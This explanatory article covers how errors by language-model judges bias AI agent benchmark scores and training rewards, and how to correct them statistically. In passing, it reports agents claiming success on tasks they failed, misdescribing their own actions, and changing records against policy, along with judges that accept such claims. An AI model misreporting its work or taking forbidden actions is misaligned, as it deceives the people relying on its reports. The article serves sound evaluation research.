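# Correcting agent benchmark scores and training signals for imperfect automated judges

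## What an automated judge is and how its errors are described

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps: it calls tools, reads the results and changes things in an environment, such as a code repository, a website or an airline's booking records. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks. People usually report an agent's result on it as a success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the task asked. Developers increasingly use another language model, called the judge, to decide whether each attempt succeeded. The judge reads the record of the attempt and returns a verdict, accept or reject. Developers use these verdicts to report how good an agent is, and sometimes to train it. Judges make mistakes, and if a judge wrongly accepts more attempts than it wrongly rejects, the reported success rate is too high. If it wrongly rejects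 more, the rate is too low. Statisticians developed ways to correct this kind of bias in the results of medical tests and human examiners, and researchers are now applying them to agents.

A run (or trajectory) is the record of one attempt at a task, including the tool calls, intermediate results and final answer. The same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators often repeat each task and treat the success rate as an estimate of a probability. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes a run from its outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, a benchmark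 of simulated customer service, for cases where the agent said it had completed the task but the environment showed that it had failed. These cases made up 3% of failures in the telecom tasks and 45–48% in other domains.

### People, scripts and models as evaluators

Human experts remain the usual standard for judging open-ended work, but they are slow. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, needed an estimated 200 person-hours to label the feedback that five language models wrote on 366 faulty student programs. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, estimate that an automated grader takes less than a thousandth of the time and money that non-expert human graders do, with accuracy at least as good. The savings are a rough calculation from a pilot with three graders per benchmark, but they would still be large even if the calculation were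 far off. They matter most when evaluation is continuous, as it is during model training.

Three kinds of automated evaluator stand in for people:

- **Test suites** execute the agent's work. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives agents real bug reports, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.
- **Rule and state checks** compare an answer with an expected string, or query the environment directly. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, looks in the shop's backend to see that an order exists.
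- **Language-model judges** read the run, usually with a written rubric, and decide as a human marker would. They suit tasks whose success nobody can put into a script, such as a research summary or a support conversation.

Scripts are fast and repeatable, but they also make errors, so the vocabulary for judge errors applies to them too. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After fixes, and with a less restrictive software scaffold around the model, the score rose to 95%.

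A language-model judge can also err because the material it is given leaves out evidence. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that files, database records and live web pages may lie outside the text of a run, so a run can look complete and still contradict the real end state. Judges can also reject runs that succeeded. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that this happened on phone tasks because a setting changed without any visible sign, or because the judge relied on the last screenshot and missed evidence from earlier steps. The survey describes judges that can gather more evidence by reopening files or querying the environment before they decide, but it found uneven gains from them on existing tests of judges.

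The average of any evaluator's verdicts over all runs is the judged success rate, which is used in leaderboards, papers and decisions about releasing a product. Individual verdicts can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained (the policy) becomes more likely to repeat behavior that earned a 1 and less likely to repeat behavior that earned a 0.

### The table of truth against verdict

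Suppose an agent completes 500 runs and succeeds in 200 of them, a true success rate of 40%. A judge reads all 500 and accepts 90% of the successful runs and 30% of the failed ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Run failed | 90 (false positives) | 210 (true negatives) | 300 |
| Total | 270 | 230 | 500 |

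The judge accepts 270 runs, so the benchmark score is 54% for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time. A third of the accepted runs are failures, so if the same verdicts served as rewards, a third of the rewards would go to failed runs.

Every standard measure of a judge is a ratio of cells in this table.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or true-positive rate (TPR) | share of successful runs that the judge accepts | 180/200 = 0.90 |
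| False-negative rate (FNR) | share of successful runs that the judge rejects; 1 − sensitivity | 20/200 = 0.10 |
| Specificity, or true-negative rate | share of failed runs that the judge rejects | 210/300 = 0.70 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | share of failed runs that the judge accepts; 1 − specificity | 90/300 = 0.30 |
| Youden's J | TPR − FPR | 0.60 |
| Positive predictive value | share of accepted runs that succeeded | 180/270 = 0.67 |

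To fill in the rows, each run needs a reference label, which is the best available statement of whether the run succeeded. The label can come from an expert, a test or a database check. Error rates are always relative to these reference labels, which can also be wrong. Dev and colleagues caution against treating human labels as a gold standard.

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate start from the truth and ask what the judge does with it. Positive predictive value starts from the verdict and asks what lies behind it, and so it depends on how often the agent succeeds. The judged rate depends on that too. Both *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write it as a sum of two streams, the successes the judge recognises and the failures it lets through:

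judged rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

For the example, this gives 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.54. The same judge distorts other agents' scores quite differently.

| True success rate | Judged success rate | Failures among accepted runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 75% |
| 40% | 54% | 33% |
| 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 84% | 4% |

Lee and colleagues use these same error rates to illustrate the pattern. False positives and false negatives cancel when an agent's true success rate equals FPR/(FPR + FNR), here 0.75. Agents below that rate score too high because the judge accepts more failures than it rejects successes. Above it, false rejections outnumber false acceptances, so scores come out too low. A lenient judge therefore inflates the scores of weak agents most and narrows the measured gap between weak and strong ones.

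If a judge has the same error rates on two agents, the gap between their judged success rates is J times the gap between their true success rates. With J = 0.60, a true lead of ten percentage points appears as six. A perfect judge has J = 1. At J = 0, the judge accepts failed and successful runs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about which agent is better.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

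Developers commonly validate a judge by reporting its accuracy, measured as how often it agrees with human labels. But accuracy doesn't show whether a judge's errors make the score too high or too low. The judge in the example is correct on 390 of 500 runs, an accuracy of 78%. A very strict judge that accepts no failures but rejects 110 of the 200 successes is also 78% accurate, yet it reports a success rate of 18%. A judge with 55 errors of each kind would have the same accuracy and report exactly 40%, the true success rate, because its errors cancel.

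Accuracy also depends on the proportion of good and bad work in the validation data. In the study of programming feedback by Jain and colleagues, only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most of their 14 judges accepted more than 96% of the valid items and rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with exactly those rates would be about 91% accurate on such data, while a judge that accepted everything would be 92.5% accurate.

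*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) extends this criticism to other common measures. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, ignores true negatives. Cohen's kappa measures consistency between two raters, adjusted for chance, and shifts when one class is rare. The paper recommends J or balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order as J. In one of its examples, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which are violations. The first judge has 85% accuracy and a J of 0.61, and the second has 90% accuracy and a J of 0.49. The second judge scores higher on both accuracy and F1, although it would shrink real differences between models more.

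The argument is sound for its stated purpose of comparing models, but it does not extend to interpreting a single score. In the same case, the judge with the higher J reports a violation rate of about 20% and its rival reports about 12%, so the rival's uncorrected figure is closer to the true 8.3%. J also does not show whether a judge's reported rate is too high or too low. A judge with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10 has the same J of 0.60 as the judge in the running example, yet it would report 34% for the same agent instead of 54%. Interpreting a reported success rate therefore requires both error rates.

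### The medical and psychometric background

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947, and William Youden proposed J in 1950 as a summary of a diagnostic test, although the philosopher C. S. Peirce had published the same formula in 1884. In a common teaching example, 2,030 people, 30 of whom have bowel cancer, take a test with 67% sensitivity and 91% specificity. The test flags 200 people, nearly 10% of the group, although only 1.5% have the disease, and nine in ten of those flagged don't have it. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for working back from the 10% to the 1.5%, the disease's prevalence. When the formula is used for agents, an agent's true success rate takes the place of prevalence.

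Psychometrics, the statistical study of tests, raises a different concern, that examiners may differ in how severely they mark the same exam and that one examiner may mark it differently on another day. Researchers have begun to study language-model judges in this way. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) cites work by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty that measures judge reliability with a psychometric coefficient. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separates a judge's systematic bias from its random noise.

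### Random and systematic error

Random error is the part of a judge's error that changes when the same judge reads the same run again. Systematic error is the part that remains in the verdict it gives most often. An FPR of 0.30 can come from either. The judge might accept each failed run on three readings out of ten, or it might accept 90 particular failures on every reading and always reject the other 210. A single pass gives a judged rate of about 54% in both cases, so only repeated readings can distinguish them. If the judge reads each run 25 times and the majority verdict is used, the judged rate falls to about 41%, close to the truth, when the errors are purely random on both successful and failed runs, but stays at 54% when they are fixed. Averaging all the verdicts instead would leave the rate at 54% in both cases.

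Real judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same input. Ayyagari ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times over identical chat-benchmark comparisons, with the setting that controls randomness at zero, and about 5% of verdicts still flipped. Most of these flips cancelled out in the totals, and no model's overall win or loss against the baseline changed between passes. However, the top ranks did change with noisier judges in the same study, so the stability of the results depends on the judge.

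Repeating the judgment does little to reduce the rest of the error. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled the same judge several times on pairwise comparisons and took the majority vote. For the smallest model they tested, accuracy rose from 0.463 with one vote to 0.482 with five. Errors on repeated votes had a correlation above 0.94 for judges in that model family; a correlation of 1 would mean that every repeat fails on the same items. Pooling different models may not remove the error either. A majority vote of the 14 judges in the study by Jain and colleagues rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback.

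Even the examples in a judge's prompt can cause systematic error. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of accepted answers among those examples in a video question-answering task. Examples skewed toward acceptance pushed the judge's acceptance rate 29.5 points above human consensus on one dataset and 19.5 on another. An equal skew toward rejection moved the rate by no more than 1.5 points. A team that reused the lenient prompt would get the same inflated figure each time and might trust it because it was stable.

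Adding tasks to a benchmark does not remove the bias caused by a judge's errors. Schultzberg (2026) notes in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that more tasks reduce sampling noise, which only makes a biased estimate more precise. With 500 runs, the usual 95% interval around the example's judged rate of 54% is about 50% to 58%, which already excludes the true rate of 40%. With 50,000 runs, the interval would narrow to less than half a point either side of 54%.

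## How often judges accept failed runs

Researchers who compared judges' verdicts with more reliable labels found false-positive rates from under 10% to over 90%. The rate depends on the task, the judge model and the evidence it receives.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges with six experts' labels on 1,302 web-browsing runs by four agents. Two studies cover simulated customer service. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used four models to judge 1,240 conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) generated 2,160 runs on τ²-bench, and two annotators labeled 120 of them by hand. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) counted how many faults the automatic quality gate of a commercially used food-ordering agent caught in simulated conversations. The programming feedback that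 Jain and colleagues studied is a simpler case, because the judge reads a single comment and no agent acts.

| Study | Task | Judge | Reference label | Sample | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Web browsing | GPT-4o | Experts | 1,106 test runs | 13%* | 17% |
| Lù and colleagues | Web browsing | Benchmarks' own rules | Experts | 1,106 test runs | 4%* | 44% |
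| Li | Customer service (τ-bench) | GPT-5 mini | Database check | 1,240 runs | 57% | 19% |
| Li | Customer service (τ-bench) | GPT-6 Sol | Database check | 1,240 runs | 7% | 79% |
| Im | Customer service (τ²-bench) | GPT-4.1 mini | Benchmark's scoring | 2,160 runs | 92% | 1%* |
| Im | Customer service (τ²-bench) | GPT-4.1 mini | Two annotators | 120 runs | 92%* | 3%* |
| Im | Customer service (τ²-bench) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Two annotators | 120 runs | 30%* | 23%* |
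| Jain and colleagues | Feedback on student programs | Most of 14 models | Experts | About 6,000 comments | Over 75% | Under 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Food ordering | Quality gate | Human review | 23 faults in 100 conversations | Missed all 23 | Not measured |

Starred rates are calculated from other figures in the studies. For example, the annotators' labels imply that 43.2% of Im's runs failed. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 39.9% of all runs, which is 92% of the failed runs (39.9 / 43.2).

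A judge with a low false-positive rate can still be a poor judge. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of failed conversations, but it also rejected 79% of the successful ones, so its J was just 0.14. Li's other two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had false-positive and false-negative rates between 25% and 42%. On code patches, where Li used test results as the reference, the judges' median false-positive rates were 40% to 66%.

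Stronger models can do much better. In Im's sample, replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.6 Sol raised J from about 0.04 to 0.47, although the stronger judge still accepted nearly a third of the failures. Of the judges Jain and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

The food-ordering gate missed every fault largely because it never used the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these notes made the gate fail a conversation. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and cart contents under brand voice. In an earlier batch, the gate had caught two of nine recurring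 problems. These figures describe the whole pipeline, and the judge's own error rate is unknown.

### Web agents: judges overstate success and rules understate it

No judge in AgentRewardBench had a positive predictive value above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs that each judge accepted were failures. The false-positive rate is a different measure, the share of all failures that a judge accepts. Experts counted about 27% of the same runs as successes, according to Li's figures. In 100 such runs, the GPT-4o judge accepts about 22 of the 27 successes and 10 of the 73 failures, a false-positive rate of 13%. The judged success rate is therefore about 32%, five points above the experts' rate.

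The benchmarks' own rules err in the other direction, by rejecting successful runs. In the same 100 runs, they accept about 15 successes and 3 failures, for a reported success rate of 18%. Many of the false rejections come from rigid matching. One agent, asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The rule rejected the answer because it contained more than the park's name.

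The success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, show the same pattern for each agent:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge and the rules both rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. Averaging their scores would therefore still give the wrong order, even though one score is too high and the other too low. The judge was generally lenient, but on WorkArena++, a benchmark of office tasks, it understated the success rates of two of the four agents.

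### What misleads a judge

Lù and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4o judge's errors and found that it easily accepted an agent's own account of its actions. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a shop page. The agent opened a product in the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this claim. In another, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, then stated that it had succeeded.

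Judges can also accept nearly finished work as complete. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal of a certain kind. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* describes similar errors on phones, where judges accepted screens that merely resembled the target, overlooked missing parts of a task, or ignored a constraint such as a date or the word "nearest".

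*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested whether judges can spot false successes, meaning failed runs in which the agent reports that it completed the task. Five models scored about 95 false successes and 105 real ones from τ²-bench on how likely each run was to have failed. The paper measured their accuracy by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

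The best combination of judge and prompt scored 0.640, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message hidden. The prompts tested included a checklist, a turn-by-turn review and a version with the benchmark's full task specification. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on tasks outside their training data, so the transcripts contained usable signs of failure. But the classifiers had learned from labeled examples, and their scores fell to 0.70 or less when they were trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse.

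An AUROC doesn't give a false-positive rate, because it doesn't depend on the threshold a judge uses to accept or reject runs. The test also left out failures that the agent admitted. Judges gave those runs higher failure scores than false successes, so the judges would probably do better on a full mix of runs. The study's other headline figure, a best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld (a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps), is weak evidence about false acceptance because it comes from comparing false successes with admitted failures. A perfect judge would reject both groups and score about 0.5.

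#### Confident closing messages

The same study attributes the errors on τ²-bench to confident closing messages. Judges rated runs 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent used wording such as "successfully" than when it admitted failure. This comparison can't show that confident wording misleads judges, because an admission of failure is good evidence that the run failed.

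In a small, more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote honest closing messages as confident reports of success, while the tool calls stayed the same. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdicts on 11 of 45 runs. But removing the closing message raised AUROC by less than 0.08 for four of the five judges and lowered it for the fifth, so the message explains only part of the problem.

Li ran a larger, randomized experiment on coding tasks and found no such effect. It used 2,100 patches (proposed code changes) from 21 coding agents on 100 software issues. Three judges assessed each patch in three versions: alone, with the agent's own final message, and with the same agent's message about a different issue, to check whether any extra text would change the verdict. On about 820 failed patches, adding the agent's own message changed the judges' acceptance rates by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6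 percentage points. All three changes were compatible with zero, and the 95% intervals rule out an average increase of more than about 3.5 points.

These results can both be right, because the experiments changed different things. Li added a message to a patch that the judge could inspect directly. The rewriting test replaced an admission of failure with a false claim, in conversations where the judge had to infer the database's state from tool results. Confident messages may mislead judges mainly when other evidence is hard to read, but neither study tested this. Li's result doesn't cover judges that read an agent's full reasoning, as in the web examples.

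#### Errors across several turns and missing evidence

A judge can detect some faults only by comparing different parts of a conversation. In one of the food-ordering scenarios, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should check the cart against the allergy before confirming. A judge that scores only the tone of the last reply can't detect whether it did.

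Zhang and colleagues rate the judge's ability to catch faults as medium for those in a single message, such as an invented statistic, and close to none for those that depend on the whole session. These are summary ratings without a measured rate for each type of fault, and the gate's faulty wiring makes them harder to interpret.

A judge also can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in its input. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in simulated support-desk runs, including four types that left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type. It would have flagged the fault-free originals just as often, because its input was identical for both. The share of planted faults a judge catches can therefore be misleading without the false-alarm rate on matching clean runs. When Mohammadi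 told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of the four types and none of 100 clean runs.

Real transcripts are messier than this test, and a judge that is shown the agent's actions can still accept a failed run. In Im's 120 labeled runs, the annotators found 11 in which the agent changed the database although the airline's or shop's policy did not allow it. GPT-4.1 mini was given the tool calls and accepted all 11. Im had shortened long transcripts, but the judge still accepted 10 when given the full text. A simple script caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred. The script did not check the content of expected changes, and it missed 25 runs in which such a change was wrong or badly timed.

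### Tests and state checks also err

Judges are often measured against scripted checks, so errors in those checks matter too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The benchmark intentionally includes impossible tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set. In one example, a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but the check passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged, including one that never replies.

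Other checks fail for different reasons. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shapes or memory layouts. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

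Im's annotations give a rough error rate for τ²-bench's scoring, which compares the final database and the agent's actions with a stored solution. The scoring accepted about 16% of the runs that annotators thought the agent had handled incorrectly and rejected about 20% of those they thought it had handled correctly. Some of these disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes. Overall, the scoring agreed with the annotators on 82% of runs, compared with 58% for GPT-4.1 mini and 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

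### Disagreement over what counts as success

Sometimes a judge's verdict differs from the benchmark's because the two use different definitions of success. In one of Im's runs, a customer asks to cancel a flight reservation that airline policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it, and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark fails the run because the reservation should still exist. A judge that isn't given the policy may accept the run because the customer got what they asked for.

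Im tested this explanation by giving the judges the policy. GPT-4.1 mini still accepted all 11 runs with forbidden changes, so for this judge the missing policy wasn't the main problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had accepted 6 of the 11 without the policy and accepted none with it. But with the policy, it also rejected 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered correct in every respect. The annotators had agreed to overlook missteps that the agent corrected before the end, so some of these rejections may reflect a stricter standard.

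Li found clearer evidence of a different standard in GPT-6 Sol's explanations of its verdicts. Under τ-bench's policies, agents must not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. The database check ignores this rule, but Li asked judges whether the agent had followed the policy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's conversations that had passed the database check, and about 32% of its explanations cited the rule. It also rejected 236 of GPT-4o's passing conversations, but never cited the rule. The rejections that cited the rule count as false negatives against the database check, but they could be correct under a definition of success that includes the policy.

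A corrected score measures whatever the reference labels measure. If the labels come from a database check, the score estimates how often the agent leaves the database in the right state, even if the judge was prompted to check whether the agent followed policy. A team that wants to measure policy compliance as well needs reference labels for that too.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined runs that τ-bench had counted as successes for three agents. They found that 27% to 78% of these runs, depending on the agent and domain, involved a violation such as breaking a policy, giving the customer false information or ignoring a stated preference. The gap mostly reflects a different definition of success, since τ-bench's scoring does not check most of these points. The percentages are also uncertain because GPT-5 decided what counted as a violation. People find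 this hard to judge too. Im's two annotators agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of runs at first, and in 74% after they settled on a narrower definition.

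## Correcting one agent's score with known error rates

An evaluator who knows how often a judge accepts successful and failed runs can work back from the judged success rate to the true one. In the running example, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 accepts 270 of 500 runs. If all 500 runs had failed, it would have accepted about 150, which is 120 fewer. Each successful run adds 0.60 to the expected number of acceptances, because the judge accepts it with probability 0.90 instead of 0.30. The 120 extra acceptances therefore imply 120 / 0.60 = 200 successful runs, or 40%.

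The general formula follows from the equation for the judged rate, TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate). Grouping the terms that contain the true rate gives:

judged rate = FPR + J × true rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (judged rate − FPR) / J

In the example, this gives (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.40. Rogan and Gladen gave the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), after showing that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The formula requires error rates that hold for the runs being scored, but no reference labels for those runs.

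### Where the raw score is too high or too low

Subtracting the true rate from the judged rate gives the error in the raw score:

raw score − true rate = FPR − (FPR + FNR) × true rate

The error is zero at the crossing point, FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is 0.75 in the running example. Raw scores are too high below that point and too low above it.

Real judges can have very different crossing points. In Im's customer-service runs, GPT-4.1 mini's crossing point was about 97%, based on the annotators' labels, so it would overstate the success of almost any agent. GPT-6 Sol's was about 8% in Li's experiment, so it would understate almost any agent's success.

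### How uncertain the corrected score is

The correction makes random error larger as well as removing bias. The raw score of 54% on 500 runs has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Dividing by J raises this to 3.7 points, even if the evaluator knows both error rates exactly. In practice, the evaluator estimates them from a validation sample, which adds two more sources of error. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance formula from the 1978 paper, and Lee and colleagues apply the same formula to language-model judges:

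variance = [A + B + C] / J²

Here n is the number of scored runs, m₀ the number of failed validation runs and m₁ the number of successful ones. The table shows the three terms for the example, with 100 validation runs of each kind.

| Term | Source of uncertainty | Formula | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Scored runs | judged rate × (1 − judged rate) / n | 0.00050 | 36% |
| B | Failed validation runs | (1 − true rate)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / m₀ | 0.00076 | 54% |
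| C | Successful validation runs | true rate² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / m₁ | 0.00014 | 10% |

The terms add up to 0.0014. Dividing by J², which is 0.36, gives a variance of 0.0039 and a standard error of 0.062. The 95% interval extends about 12 points either side of 40%, compared with 4 points for the raw score.

Scoring more runs reduces only the first term. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would stay at 0.05 unless people labeled more validation runs. Labels on failed runs help most here because the agent fails more often than it succeeds and the judge is less consistent on failures. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would assign about 119 of the 200 to failed runs, but this would lower the standard error only from 0.062 to 0.060.

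The same effort might be better spent labeling a random sample of the agent's own runs. With 200 of these labels and no judge, the interval would be about 7 points either side. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Lee and colleagues reported that none of the judges they tested was yet accurate enough for a corrected score to beat human labels alone.

#### The Lang–Reiczigel interval

The simplest way to build an interval is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, but the result can be badly inaccurate when validation samples are small. If a judge happens to accept none of 20 failed runs, the estimated FPR is zero and so is term B, as though the evaluator knew the FPR exactly.

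Lang and Reiczigel proposed a better interval in 2014, which Lee and colleagues use for judges. Before applying the formula, the method adds about two imaginary acceptances and two imaginary rejections to the scored runs, and one acceptance and one rejection to each group of validation runs. It then shifts the center of the interval slightly and cuts off any part below 0 or above 1. In the example, the interval runs from 27% to 52%, almost the same as the simple one, because the validation sample is fairly large and neither error rate is close to zero.

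In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) compared several intervals on about a million simulated data sets. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The Lang–Reiczigel interval came close to 95% and was sometimes slightly too wide. Four older intervals, including Rogan and Gladen's, contained the true value much less often, and three of these treat the error rates as known.

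Lee and colleagues also tested the interval on judges with the same error rates as the running example, using 1,000 scored runs and 200 labels. The interval contained the true success rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. The usual interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few true rates. They then tested their interval on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the human result in 95% to 99% of trials and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Lee and colleagues split the votes at random into validation and test data, so the judge's error rates differed between the two only by chance. They could differ by more when an evaluator reuses old error rates on a new agent.

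### How the correction can fail

#### Estimates below 0 or above 1

If the estimated error rates are right, the judged rate should lie between the FPR (the rate for an agent that always fails) and the TPR (the rate for one that always succeeds), or between 30% and 90% in the example. If the judge accepted only 28% of an agent's runs, the corrected success rate would be (0.28 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about −3%. If it accepted 93%, the corrected rate would be 105%.

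Chance alone can produce such results. Suppose the example's judge scores 500 runs by an agent that truly succeeds 5% of the time. The expected judged rate is 33%, three points above the FPR. If the FPR is estimated from 100 failed validation runs, the estimate will often be off by more than three points, and the corrected rate will be negative more than a quarter of the time. In Flor and colleagues' simulations, which covered the full range of true rates, 4% of estimates fell below 0% or above 100%.

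Evaluators usually replace a negative estimate with 0 and an estimate above 1 with 1. This can hide a problem, because an impossible estimate can also mean that the error rates don't apply to the runs being scored. Flor and colleagues suggest leaving the score uncorrected until the reason is clear. Similarly, Edwards and colleagues say that evaluators who lack validation data and try a range of plausible error rates should discard any combination that could not have produced the observed rate.

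However, a corrected score can be plausible even when the error rates are wrong. Suppose the judge's FPR on the agent's runs is 0.20, but the evaluator uses 0.30. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would get a judged rate of 48% and a corrected rate of 30%. The correction would replace an 8-point overestimate with a 10-point underestimate.

The web-browsing results of Lù and colleagues show a similar problem. Across five benchmarks, the GPT-4o judge had an FPR of about 13% and a TPR of 83%. On WebArena, it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate at 64%, while experts put it at 55%. Correcting the judge's figure with the overall rates raises it to 73%, twice as far from the experts' figure. The judge's error rates on these runs evidently differed from its overall rates.

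#### Judges with a small J

At J = 0, the formula divides by zero, and no correction can recover the true success rate. When J is positive but small, the formula gives an estimate, but it is often too imprecise to be useful. The table applies the variance formula to error rates from the studies of real judges, again assuming an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, 500 scored runs, and 100 validation runs of each kind.

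| Judge | Task | TPR | FPR | J | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Web browsing | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.70 | ±9 points |
| Running example | – | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | ±12 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Customer service (τ²-bench) | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.47 | ±16 points |
| GPT-5 mini | Customer service (τ-bench) | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.24 | ±32 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | Customer service (τ-bench) | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.14 | ±38 points |

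For GPT-4.1 mini, whose J in Im's labeled sample was about 0.04, the interval would cover every value from 0% to 100%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found the same problem in practice when two judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. The judges' estimated J values were 0.09 and 0.18, and the corrected intervals covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. The weaker judge's interval for J included zero, so its verdicts may have carried no information.

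#### When the raw score is closer to the truth

A corrected score can be less biased than the raw one and still be further from the truth on average, because it is noisier. Statisticians compare the two using mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, which counts both bias and random error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports that Greiner (2003), in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*, found that the corrected estimate sometimes has the larger mean squared error.

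In the running example, the correction reduces the root mean squared error from about 14 points to 6. But for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, the correction raises it from about 3 points to 5. That agent is close to the crossing point of 75%, so the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel and the correction mostly adds noise. With these sample sizes, the raw score has a smaller error than the corrected score for any true success rate between about 62% and 88%. More validation labels would narrow this range.

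This is a better reason to report both scores, with the error rates and an interval, than to report raw scores alone, because an evaluator has to measure the error rates to find out where the band lies. If the labeled runs are a random sample of the runs being scored, a different correction always has a smaller mean squared error than Rogan and Gladen's, according to *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021).

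### The Bayesian version and the 2020 antibody survey

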